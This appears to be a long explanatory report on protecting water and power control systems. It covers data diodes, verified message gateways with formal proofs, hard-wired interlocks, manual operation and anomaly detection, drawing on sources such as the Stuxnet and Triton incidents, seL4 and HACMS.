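The servers are necessary because most network programs rely on replies. Normally, the receiving computer confirms each batch of data and the sender repeats anything unconfirmed. No confirmation can cross a diode, so software on each side has to act in place of the computer on the other side, as *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes. The plant's server has a normal two-way connection with the historian, the office server has a separate one with the copy, and only the readings pass between the servers.

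The *Data Diode Security Target* from sec-certs describes a commercial diode whose sending and receiving halves are on separate circuit boards with separate power supplies, which presumably prevents shared wiring from carrying a signal back.

The hardware can be much simpler. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) describe a diode they assembled from ordinary network converters and a fibre splitter. They covered the unwanted light source with electrical tape. The sending converter would not transmit unless it detected incoming light, so they looped part of its own beam back to it.

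### Why an "outbound only" firewall is weaker

A unidirectional gateway is a data diode with software on each side that copies servers or data streams across it. NIST's glossary entry *Data Diode* treats the two terms as synonyms, but a buyer needs to know whether the price includes the software. A firewall set to "outbound only" is a different kind of device, though the name suggests the same protection.

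| Device | What stops incoming data | What an attacker who controls the office server can do |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall set to "outbound only" | Software rules | Send harmful replies to the plant's requests, or attack the firewall itself |
| Bare data diode | No light source facing the plant | Nothing to the plant through this link |
| Unidirectional gateway | No light source facing the plant | Falsify the office copy of the data, but nothing to the plant through this link |

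An "outbound only" firewall rule normally means that the plant must start each connection. The firewall still lets replies in, because ordinary programs would fail without them. If an attacker controls the office server that the plant contacts, those replies can carry an attack.

An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the firewall to change its rules. The US Defense Department research programme SERDP-ESTCP, which set out to demonstrate a cheaper commercial diode, objected that firewalls need constant patches, which protect only against known threats. Story and den Besten warn that AI could expose more organisations to attacks through unknown flaws, which attackers previously reserved for valuable targets.

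The software around a diode can have flaws. An intruder might take over the office server completely and fill the planners' screens with false readings. But the server has no light source pointing at the plant, and no program can create one, so the guarantee does not depend on flawless software.

The guarantee depends on correct installation. Story and den Besten connected their two test computers with an ordinary network cable as well as the diode, to run thousands of trials automatically. This was harmless in a laboratory, but a cable like that left in a plant would bypass the diode and remove its protection.

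A diode's protection depends on its direction. A plant's diode keeps commands out but sends the plant's data to a less secure network, where an intruder could still steal it. Armed forces often install diodes the other way round, so that information can enter a secret network but cannot leave it.

### What happens when nobody can ask for a resend

Suppose the plant sends 500 readings a second, or 43.2 million a day, to the copy of its historian, and 1 in 10,000 is lost. The office server can detect gaps in the numbering but cannot request the lost readings, so the copy ends up missing 4,320 readings a day.

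The usual remedy is to send everything more than once. If the plant sends each reading twice and the losses are independent, a reading disappears only when both copies do:

43,200,000 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 0.4 a day

That is about one reading every two or three days. However, Story and den Besten found that losses were not independent when they sent terabytes of data through their diode. Packets, the small units in which networks carry data, were often lost in clusters. Almost all the losses happened because the receiving program had fallen behind, so a second copy sent immediately after the first might well be lost too. If the second copy were lost in one of every ten cases where the first was, the plant would lose 432 readings a day, a thousand times as many as if losses were independent.

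Spacing the copies apart largely solves this. Story and den Besten's program sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, so it can recover from a burst of up to 100 lost packets. With two copies, all 40,000 of their test transfers on Linux computers succeeded. A basic program without this protection failed in about 6 per cent of its 10,000 transfers.

A short delay does not protect against a long interruption. If the office server stopped for ten minutes, the copy would miss 300,000 readings. The plant's historian would still have them, so a planner could phone the control room and ask for the file again, or the plant could resend each day's file overnight. The diode can leave the office record incomplete here, but that matters much less than an interruption to the process.

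### What a diode does not stop

A data diode closes one wired route into a plant's network, but engineers still install software updates, load new control programs and connect laptops to diagnose faults. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), draft guidance from the US nuclear regulator, lists physical access, wired and wireless connections, the supply chain, and portable media and devices among the ways an attacker might get access to a digital system.

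Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack by another route. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers had to get the malware across an air gap. NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, a statement by the US nuclear industry's policy organisation, attributes Stuxnet's spread to portable media. A diode on the plant's network boundary would not have stopped malware from a memory stick plugged in behind it.

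Stuxnet also showed operators normal readings while the centrifuges were failing. A diode would have passed those false readings on to the office. It protects the plant from outside messages but does not check whether the data leaving the plant is accurate.

NEI reports that American nuclear plants limit each portable device to authorised tasks, restrict its movement from less secure to more secure equipment, and scan it for viruses. It considers the plants "well protected" against attacks like Stuxnet. Restricting movement is probably more useful than scanning, since a scanner that looks for known malware can miss new malware.

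A supplier can also deliver software that an attacker has already altered. The update may pass the plant's tests, because the attacker has no reason to make it fail immediately. An insider can attack without a network connection. NEI says that plants use extra screening and behavioural observation for people who work on digital equipment, protections that no network device can provide.

A diode might increase the risk from portable media. If engineers used to download updates over the network and now carry them in, attackers lose a remote route but gain a manual one. The manual route is slower and harder to use interactively, so the exchange is usually worthwhile, but only if the plant also controls what people bring in.

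### Sites that need commands from outside

An outbound diode suits a treatment plant whose operators sit in a control room on the site, but not the hilltop tank if the control centre needs to change its setpoints. With a diode on the tank's only link, operators could monitor the water level, but somebody would have to drive to the tank to change the level at which the pump stops.

The town could therefore put the control centre and the tank on the same side of the boundary, and install the diode between the control centre and the offices. Operators could still send commands to the tank, while an intruder in the billing department could not use the office link to reach either the tank or the control centre. The connection between the control centre and the tank would need its own protection. If it ran through a cellular modem with a public address, the diode would not block attacks that came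 through the modem.

An outbound diode can directly protect a site that needs only monitoring. For example, a remote tank with its own depth sensor and controller could report its level without accepting any messages.

When instructions must come from a less secure network, an owner can add a second diode pointing inwards and equipment that checks the contents of each message. At the tank, the checker might accept only a new upper setpoint between 4 and 5.5 metres and reject anything else, including new control programs. Control Engineering's *How cross-domain solutions can protect OT from IT-level attacks*, which draws on the diode manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense, describes this combination of one-way flow, hardware separation and content inspection.

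The inbound diode adds less protection than the outbound one. It prevents replies from returning along the same path, which should make it harder for an attacker to explore unfamiliar equipment. But if the outbound diode sends readings to a server that the attacker also controls, they can see the results of their messages there, and the two diodes together work like a slow two-way link.

The protection now depends on the content check, which can contain mistakes. Owl suggests running it on a dedicated circuit with a limited set of functions, because engineers can test such a circuit more thoroughly than a general-purpose computer. Mathematical proof can give stronger assurance than testing. But even a perfect check would accept a harmful command that met the rule, such as a setpoint of 4 metres just before the fire brigade needed a full tank.

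### Nuclear rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires power plants to protect the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency preparedness. Its 2009 regulation doesn't require diodes, but most plants based their security plans on an industry template that strongly favours them.

In that template, NEI (2010) asks each plant to explain how it enforces the rules on data flow between its security layers. A plant that uses a diode can do this in a sentence, while one that uses a firewall must state the criteria the firewall applies. Both of NEI's sample designs put safety systems behind a diode or an air gap and use firewalls at some other boundaries.

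The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) found that 54 of the 55 operating US plants had used this template. NEI says every plant isolates its key control systems with an air gap or a hardware device. Neither source gives how many plants use diodes.

Isolation has not removed the need for inspection. Since 2022, NRC inspectors have identified hundreds of deficiencies in plants' cybersecurity programmes, according to the Inspector General. These deficiencies concern whole programmes rather than diodes specifically. From 2026, inspectors will visit every three years instead of every two, cutting inspections from 27 a year to 19.

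The NRC's June 2026 draft guidance for newer types of plant says that plants "may" use diodes to limit the boundary of a secure zone. It also considers reactors that might be operated remotely, where an outbound diode alone would not work because operators need to send commands in. Owners of such reactors would have to show that attackers could not use the remote connection to cause a serious accident or enable a physical break-in. The same month, the NRC also published a draft revision of its main cybersecurity guide for existing reactors.

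### Grid standards

The grid reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) give utilities an incentive to use diodes. Many of the requirements depend on whether someone outside a protected network can reach the equipment inside it through a "bi-directional routable protocol connection", in the definition Alrich (2017) quoted on his blog. A diode's one-way link does not meet that definition. An earlier NERC notice, described in T&D World's *NERC Recognizes Security of Unidirectional Communications*, explained when links through diodes could count as non-routable.

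A two-way connection can bring much more paperwork than a diode. *Why Consider Data Diodes for Substations?* (Jensen, 2021) gives the view of the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that transmits electricity across the western United States. Many of its substations had no two-way external connection, and adding one would have brought 37 new requirements for the equipment and new routes for attackers. The agency wanted data to help engineers locate faults and monitor the network, so it planned to try diodes instead.

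In its part of the same presentation, Owl went further and said that NERC's standards prohibit external connections into substation control networks. Jensen's slides contradict this, since a utility could not face 37 requirements for a connection that the standards prohibited. Owl made a similar claim about an NRC guide, although the NRC says compliance with its guides is not mandatory.

Outside these two industries, diodes are mostly a recommendation. In their August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommended unidirectional gateways for historian connections "where appropriate".

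### Cost, adoption and objections

Reliable adoption figures are scarce. Story and den Besten cite a 2024 industry survey that found data diodes less widely used than other security technologies and suggested that their reputation for complexity and cost might be the reason. Jensen's 2021 figures cover utilities that discussed diodes in an industry group. Four had installed one in a substation and ten were interested. Those utilities may have joined the discussion because they already cared about diodes, so the figures are weak evidence about the whole sector.

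The cost objection is partly justified. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, according to Story and den Besten, while the parts for theirs cost about $70 in 2025. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the $70 doesn't include computers or technical support. But they do show that the physical guarantee is cheap and that much of the price of commercial diodes must come from elsewhere. Different manufacturers' products also don't work with one another, and Story and den Besten note that vendors publish no data on reliability.

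Placement also affects the total cost. At $100,000 each, diodes at 32 pump stations would cost $3.2 million, but a utility that needed only one, between its control room and its offices, would spend $100,000. A small town would still be better off dealing with exposed modems first, and that may cost almost nothing.

Another objection is that diodes make outside support harder. An equipment manufacturer can't log in through an outbound diode to fix a fault, but it can receive the plant's performance data, and a gateway can send it a copy of the operators' screen. A specialist could then watch the screen and advise by telephone while someone at the plant makes the changes. This works only if someone on site can follow the advice, and a plant in a town with one operator may not have such a person at night.

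A well-run firewall is probably good enough for equipment whose failure would cause only inconvenience. For a chemical plant or a large waterworks, a diode has the advantage that its protection doesn't decline as attackers get better at finding software flaws. It could also spare owners some of the uncertainty that led Colonial Pipeline to shut down. A company whose only link between its office and control networks was a diode could rule out that route immediately, though it would still have to check for memory sticks, contractors' laptops and forgotten modems.

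## What is a verified gateway, and how far does the proof reach?

A verified gateway is a device between two networks that passes only messages meeting a stated rule and has a mathematical proof that its software or logic enforces that rule. The proof can rule out the programming mistakes that attackers look for, but it cannot show that the rule is sensible, that the hardware works or that the plant has no other way in.

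"Verified" also has a looser meaning. The NCSC and equipment makers say a gateway verifies a message when it checks the message against a rule, whether or not anybody has proved anything about the gateway itself. A buyer who sees the word in a brochure should ask which meaning is intended.

### How a gateway checks messages

An outbound data diode suits a plant that takes no instructions from outside, but some plants need outside instructions. Suppose the town hires a company whose software calculates the cheapest pump speeds for the next day. If the pump's PLC accepted connections from that company, it would also accept them from anyone who broke into the company's systems.

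The NCSC's pattern for safely importing data, which British government departments have used, deals with this by breaking the connection in the middle. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload*, from a supplier of such equipment, calls the two halves a catcher and a thrower. At the town's plant, they could work like this:

1. The catcher, on the outside, receives the company's message and ends the connection there. Engineers call this a protocol break.
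2. The catcher extracts the useful part, here a pump number and a speed, and transforms it into a very simple format.
3. The result crosses to the plant side over one-way hardware.
4. A verifier checks that it has the right structure and that the speed is allowed.
5. The thrower writes a new command and sends it to the PLC.

Nexor warns that attackers may break into the catcher and tamper with what it passes on. The verifier therefore has to treat everything from the catcher as hostile. The simple format makes that practical, because software that reads two numbers has much less to get wrong than software that opens spreadsheets, which has to handle formulas, images and small programs.

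According to *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a supplier's brochure, some departments instead wrap a complex file before it crosses the gateway and unwrap it on the other side. Somebody still has to check the file afterwards and remove any active code.

The NCSC recommends a "known good" check, which lets through only the structures and values on an approved list. If a field contains an encoded value, the gateway should decode and check that too.

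The NCSC also wants hardware to check the structure of untrusted content, because software that reads incoming data may itself have flaws. It does not consider a diode followed by ordinary software on the plant side a full solution. Glasswall, a security company, transforms data in software and verifies it on a chip whose circuits are configured only for that task.

The NCSC is phasing out its original import pattern in favour of new ones, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The new guidance describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between networks. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk.

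### A rule for a pump

Suppose the town's engineers decide that the pump must run between 600 and 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), and that its speed may change by at most 50 rpm a minute. If *s* is the last speed the gateway accepted and *n* is the new one, the gateway forwards a command only if

600 ≤ n ≤ 1,500 and |n − s| ≤ 50

and at least a minute has passed since the last accepted change. With the pump running at 700 rpm, the gateway would respond as follows:

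| Command | Response |
|---|---|
| 9,000 rpm | Refuses it, because it exceeds 1,500 |
| 1,400 rpm | Refuses it, because the change is 700 rpm |
| 740 rpm | Passes it |
| 750 rpm, then 50 more each minute up to 1,400 | Passes every step |

The last row could be an attack. Doubling the speed of a typical water pump roughly quadruples the pressure it can produce, and that pressure might burst an old main if a valve further along is closed. Every command follows the rule, so the gateway lets them all through. But the rise of 700 rpm takes 14 minutes (700 ÷ 50). If an alarm sounds at 1,000 rpm, the operators hear it after six minutes and have eight minutes left to react.

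That time helps only if somebody is there to respond. A patient attacker could also add 50 rpm a day and reach 1,400 in two weeks, which might look like a seasonal rise in demand. The rule limits how fast an attacker can cause harm, but people or other equipment still have to recognise it.

The check can be even simpler if the outside system asks for a point within the safe range instead of sending a raw value, as Ginter suggests in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*. The company might ask for 40 per cent, and the plant's own equipment would convert that to 600 + 0.4 × 900 = 960 rpm. No valid message could then mean 9,000 rpm. Ginter concedes that most owners have to use whatever protocol their vendors provide. He works for Waterfall, which sells one-way gateways, but this suggestion does not depend on buying them.

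### What a proof adds to testing

The town could test the gateway by sending it thousands of commands, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody tries. *seL4*, a paper first published in 2009 about an operating system component of the same name, gives the example of a tiny program that divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Two well-chosen tests run every line of it and find nothing wrong, yet the program fails when the larger number is zero, as with 0 and −1.

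Trying everything is rarely possible. A 64-bit message has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need 585 years. Formal verification covers all of them by reasoning about the program mathematically. It has three parts:

- **The specification** states exactly what the program must do. For the pump, it must forward only commands that meet the rule. It must also forward every command that does, since a gateway that blocked everything would satisfy the first requirement.
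- **The model** describes in mathematics how the program and the machine under it behave.
- **The proof** shows, step by step, that everything the program can do in the model meets the specification. A separate program called a proof checker confirms each step.

A proof is especially valuable for the parser, the code that reads incoming messages. The gateway has to read a command before it can check it against the rule, so an attacker might exploit a flaw in the parser with a message that the rule would have blocked. *HACMS*, a case study from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to faulty parsers.

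### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system and keeps the other programs on a computer isolated from one another. If an attacker takes over the kernel, no other software on the machine is safe. The seL4 kernel is unusually small, and its creators proved that about 7,500 lines of its code do what the specification describes.

The proof took about 20 person-years, of which about nine went into reusable tools and methods and 11 into seL4 itself. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six person-years. In the last stage of the work they found 160 bugs, and testing and other checks had caught only 16 of them. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

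The time needed to change the code afterwards varied widely. One small new feature took a day to build and less than a week to prove. Another small change broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on, and took about a year. This is a good reason for a gateway designer to prove the checking program correct for any speed limits, so that the town can later change 1,500 to 1,400 without a new proof.

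seL4's creators stress that its proof doesn't make it "secure for all purposes". In a gateway, seL4 mainly serves to keep the catcher, the verifier and the thrower in separate compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot move to the next. The verifier needs its own proof.

### The helicopter tests

The HACMS programme tested this kind of separation against a red team of professional attackers. Its researchers began with a hobby quadcopter and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. They then moved to Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

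*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team broke into the helicopter's original software within an hour. After the rebuild, DARPA gave the attackers six weeks to break in, and they failed. DARPA then let them start inside the compartment that ran the camera, and they could not get out. They failed again when the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board.

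This is strong evidence, partly because the red team had the design documents and source code, which real attackers usually lack. But the researchers also divided the software into compartments, rewrote much of it in a safer programming language and added new checks on who was sending commands, so the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

The helicopter's flight control computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the computer could communicate with the outside world only through another computer running seL4. A utility could similarly keep a 15-year-old PLC and put a verified gateway in front of it.

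The helicopter's designers assumed that an authorised user could order anything, even a crash, because a military commander might have a reason to. They saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who stole that user's identity. The town's problem is easier because a utility has no reason to run its pump at 9,000 rpm. Its gateway can refuse that command whoever sends it.

Later work has tried to reduce rewriting. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified drone software in a sealed compartment on seL4 during a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. The kernel controlled everything that entered or left the compartment.

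### AI and the cost of proofs

If every proof took years of specialists' time, few makers of industrial gateways could afford one. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this. He argued that language models suit the work because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse) and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

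The proofs cover 239 programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses to test the libraries with varied inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each program finishes without crashing or misusing memory on every input under 64 megabytes, not only the many inputs already tested.

This is a much narrower property than the one proved for seL4. Proving it for the pump gateway would show that no message could crash the device or corrupt its memory, which would remove a common way for attackers to get in, but it would not show that the gateway refuses a command to run the pump at 9,000 rpm.

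The proofs also assume a RISC-V processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete program on x86, a processor type that is harder to model but much more widely used. Both projects worked on the compiled code that the machine runs, so an error by the compiler that produced it can't undermine the result.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, about 900 times the seL4 team's 200,000. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the figure at a billion. Nobody could read that much proof, so confidence in the result depends on the checker and on people reading the specification.

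Cheaper proofs might lower the price of a gateway. If proving the checking software took six person-years, as the seL4 team estimated for a second kernel, and each cost $250,000, the proof would cost $1.5 million, or $15,000 per gateway if the maker sold 100. If AI cut the work by nine-tenths, that would fall to $1,500 per gateway. The cost per person-year, the sales and the saving are all assumptions, and a message checker should need less work than a kernel. The hardware, support and installation would cost as much as before.

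Proofs that take less work to produce would also help against attackers who use AI. A proven property holds for every input, so even a model that searches for flaws faster than any person can't find an input that violates it. The attacker would have to look for a weakness in the proof's assumptions.

### What the proof leaves out

**A wrong specification** can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose an engineer translates a limit of 50 rpm per minute into a rule that each command may change the pump's speed by up to 50 rpm times the number of minutes since the last command. After 14 minutes without a command, the allowance is 700 rpm, so a single message can take the pump from 700 to 1,400 rpm. The proof checker would still confirm that the gateway enforces this rule.

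Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in selling that expertise, but the pump rule shows how easy it is to get a specification wrong. An engineer who knows the pump still has to choose the limits and try the rule on awkward cases.

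**Hardware faults** fall outside any proof about software. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions its results depend on. The processor and any devices that write directly to memory must work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with the processor. The proofs also assume that some startup code and a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct. If a fault flipped one bit of the pump's speed setting after the gateway checked it, 700 rpm could become 8,892. A separate speed limit on the motor would catch that, which is one reason to keep physical protections behind even a proved gateway.

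A wrong setting can remove the protection even though the proof still holds. If the checking program works for any limits and somebody types 15,000 rpm instead of 1,500, the upper limit no longer excludes 9,000 rpm. An attacker who gained access to the settings could make the same change deliberately, and could loosen the rate limit too.

The gateway cannot apply its rule to **traffic that goes around it**. Guidance from ASD's ACSC on such systems requires that nobody can bypass the components that enforce security, and that each connected network also has its own protection. A forgotten modem on the pump's PLC would let an attacker bypass a verified gateway, just as it would a diode.

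An attacker can also stop messages from arriving. Cofer and colleagues accepted that anybody could jam a radio link, so they specified what the aircraft should do when it lost contact. The town would need to decide what its pump should do when commands stop arriving, since an attacker who controlled the catcher could discard every one.

Keles supports formal verification, but he has little confidence in a system just because it is called formally verified, since people use the term to mean so many different things. A utility can ask the vendor which property it has proved, for which version of the code, and under what assumptions.

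### Does any utility have one?

It is unclear whether any water or power company runs a gateway with a formal proof of its own code. The best-documented examples are military. DARPA reports it has applied the HACMS tools to aircraft, satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The NCSC says defence and intelligence organisations have been the main users of cross-domain technology.

Gateways that check messages without such a proof are closer to ordinary industrial use. Ginter reports that more of Waterfall's customers are sending data into control networks over one-way hardware. He had seen only one earlier recommendation, from 2024, that hardware should check data entering OT, which suggests the practice is still new.

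The NCSC aims its cross-domain guidance at organisations that expect targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from one. A regional water company that takes automated instructions from outside may fit that description. A small town can often do without such a gateway by having its operator read the recommended speeds on an office computer and enter them by hand.

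## What limits the damage once an attacker is inside?

Mechanical and hard-wired protections limit the damage best because they don't respond to network commands. The mechanical ones mostly prevent floods, bursts and explosions, though, and do much less for a town if an attacker switches off its pumps. Key switches, checked backups and practised manual operation shorten an outage, and monitoring may reveal an intruder before the process goes wrong.

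### A float switch on the water tank

The PLC at the hilltop tank stops the pump when the water reaches 5 metres. If an intruder raises that setpoint above the rim, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows. Something similar happened in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, when hackers changed a setpoint on a booster pump and it stayed on after the water tower was full, according to the engineering education site Practical Engineering.

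A mechanical float switch would prevent this. Suppose the town hangs one in the tank at 5.7 metres. When the water lifts the float, a contact opens in the circuit that feeds the pump's starter, and the pump stops even if the PLC is still signalling it to run. Engineers call this a hard-wired interlock. The switch has no program or network address, so nobody can change the 5.7-metre limit without going to the tank.

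The float switch has to interrupt the pump's circuit directly. If it only sent a signal to the PLC, an attacker who had altered the PLC's program could make the PLC ignore the signal.

A float that jams low gives no protection, so staff need to lift it by hand every few months and check that the pump stops. A float that jams high keeps the pump off, and the town slowly runs out of water. The switch also can't help if an attacker turns the pump off, because it can only stop the pump.

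In *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, Lampe and Wright (2024) of Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, describe the ideal safeguard in similar terms. It is governed by physics, has no digital or network connection, is visible to staff, and complements the existing protections. In their example, an attacker switches a station's pumps on and off fast enough to damage them, causing an 18-month outage. They suggest a timer relay, a small device that can enforce a pause between starts.

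The example utility also leaves out a feature it doesn't need. It considered a networked drive that could vary the pump's speed, but chose a relay that only turns the pump on or off, so an attacker cannot run the pump at a different speed.

### Relief valves and safety systems

Designers can sometimes avoid needing a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure behind it gets too high. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, advise engineers to compare how far the equipment can push a quantity such as pressure with how much its container can withstand. If a water main can withstand 1,000 kilopascals and the pump produces at most 600 at full speed, an attacker cannot burst the main by running the pump at any steady speed.

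Refineries and chemical plants can fail in too many ways for mechanical safeguards such as springs and floats to protect them alone. Many add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the process down when a reading passes a safety limit. Its controllers are computers too, so an attacker can target them.

That happened in the 2017 Triton attack in Saudi Arabia. Hart Energy says earlier reports identified the target as the Petro Rabigh refinery complex. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the US indictment alleges that an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and his accomplices installed the malware on the refinery's safety system. Prosecutors say the attackers wanted the refinery to be able to run unsafely while appearing normal. The error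 in the malware instead triggered two emergency shutdowns. No court has tested the allegations.

Engineers usually design safety controllers to stop the process when they detect an internal fault, and here that design worked. Owners can't count on the next attacker making the same mistake. Prosecutors say the group went on to research similar American refineries in 2018 and tried and failed to break into their owner's computers. In March 2022, the FBI warned that the institute was still targeting the energy industry.

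Disabling a safety system leads to an accident only if the process also goes wrong. If the safety controllers share a network with the PLCs that run the plant, one intruder may be able to reach both. The safety system should therefore have its own sensors, its own network and its own engineering laptop. If the control room needs readings from the safety system, they can be sent through a data diode. A relief valve adds protection that doesn't depend on any computer.

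Shutting down is usually the safe choice for a refinery, but a water utility has no equivalent because stopping every pump would eventually leave the hydrants dry.

### Starting from the worst outcome

INL's method for choosing such protections is called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* gives its premise, that a skilled attacker's target network "can and will be penetrated". Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, an article for INL, describes four steps. The town might apply them like this:

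1. **Choose the outcomes it cannot tolerate.** Losing the main pumps for months would qualify, but losing a day's readings would not.
2. **Map what those functions depend on.** The pumps need power, a PLC, a modem and the integrator's remote access.
3. **Work out what an attacker would need.** This includes a route to the PLC and knowledge of how the pumps behave.
4. **Remove or disrupt the digital path.** The town might disconnect the modem or put a timer relay between the PLC and the pump.

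The first step can change what a utility buys. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) describes a fictional small utility that can accept an outage of less than a day but cannot afford to replace damaged equipment. For that utility, a relay that protects the pumps is worth more than better protection for the screens.

Oberhaus reports that INL used the method with a large natural gas company whose pipelines supply power stations. The team narrowed the danger from thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. INL developed the method and gives no measurements of reduced harm, so the case is better evidence that the method can help set priorities than that it prevents damage.

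Dale Peterson (2021) liked much of INL's method but was disappointed that it was not "primarily a consequence reduction methodology", even though INL assumes attackers will get in. His criticism is partly right, because the method's fourth step concentrates on closing digital paths. INL's later material on water pumps addresses the criticism better, because a timer relay still protects the pump when every digital path is open.

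### Locked programs and clean backups

Many PLCs have a key switch. After the July 2026 water attacks, the FBI and EPA advised utilities to keep it in the run position, which blocks unauthorised changes to the program, configuration and built-in software. Staff should move it out of that position only during updates. They also need to check the program before locking it, because the switch will otherwise preserve any changes an attacker has already made.

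At the hilltop tank, this means the integrator can't correct a program from its office until somebody drives up and turns the key. That inconvenience probably explains why some switches are left in the remote position. The key may not stop an intruder from changing setpoints, since operators have to adjust those while the plant runs. In that case, the float switch protects the tank.

A backup is useful only if it is clean, so the FBI and EPA tell utilities to check it for malicious logic before loading it. Attackers had probably been inside the Lviv heating company's network for about nine months, long enough to contaminate a recent copy. The town could calculate a fingerprint of its approved program, which is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and keep the code on paper. If the backup gives the same code, it is the program the town approved.

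After staff restore a PLC's program, an intruder who still controls the modem or an engineer's workstation may be able to alter it again. The FBI and EPA recommend reviewing all connected devices and rebuilding any that the attackers seem to have reached.

### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation kept many utilities running in 2026, but it is getting harder. *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* (Menser, 2025) notes that Aliquippa could easily switch to manual control in 2023 because most American water systems still have old analogue equipment. New systems will rely on networked instruments and controls.

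It also takes a lot of people. A utility that keeps one person at each of six pump stations around the clock needs 1,008 hours of work a week (6 × 168), or about 25 people working 40 hours each. If the tanks hold enough water for staff to visit each station only three times a day, and a visit takes two hours with travel, the total falls to 252 hours, or about six people.

Lampe and Wright's example utility has a contract that lets it staff manual operation for up to two weeks, after which it would need emergency workers. A town without such a contract might ask neighbouring towns for help, but an attack on an integrator they share could disrupt all of them at the same time.

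Operators also need to practise working through an attack. In April 2026, more than 4,000 people from 41 countries took part in Locked Shields, a NATO-linked exercise. The training company SANS Institute supplied a simulated power plant with real controllers and operator screens. Tim Conway of SANS said the aim was to learn "how you operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack". However, almost all the participants were military, not the civilians who would have to run a town's pumps. A town could practise more cheaply by running one pumping station by hand for a morning every few months.

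### Monitoring traffic and physics

Traffic on a control network is repetitive, which makes unusual activity easier to notice than on an office network. The control centre might poll the tank every 60 seconds, and months may pass before any other computer contacts the PLC. Monitoring software can learn this pattern and raise an alert when a new computer connects or somebody loads a program outside maintenance hours.

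Anomaly detection works only if no intruder was on the network when the software learned its baseline, and if somebody keeps the maintenance calendar up to date. An attacker who uses a contractor's account on a weekday morning may look normal to the software.

Another approach is to check the readings against the laws of physics. Suppose the hilltop tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, the pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 20. The water should rise by 0.4 metres an hour ((60 − 20) ÷ 100). If the screen shows a steady level, either a reading is wrong or water is escaping. To hide an overflow, an attacker would have to falsify the flow readings as well as the level.

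The check needs meters on both flows, which a small site may not have. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of a test water plant in which rules of this kind, extracted from the plant's records, flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks. Such rules miss attacks on stages without meters and changes small enough to pass for normal variation.

### How well detection works on a real plant

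*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, altered recordings of normal operation in ways an attacker might. The main results are for alterations that stay within the plant's usual limits, so an ordinary high or low alarm would not sound.

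The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged, when it was set to flag no more than 0.1 per cent of normal readings.

| Alteration | Statistical, simulator | Neural network, simulator | Statistical, real plant | Neural network, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 100% | 1% | 100% | 12% |
| Slow sensor drift with gaps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
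| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural networks never exceeded 12 per cent on the real plant. Older statistical methods, which compare each reading with a summary of normal operation, caught seven of the nine alterations completely. No detector caught the replayed readings, which is worrying because Stuxnet also showed operators normal readings.

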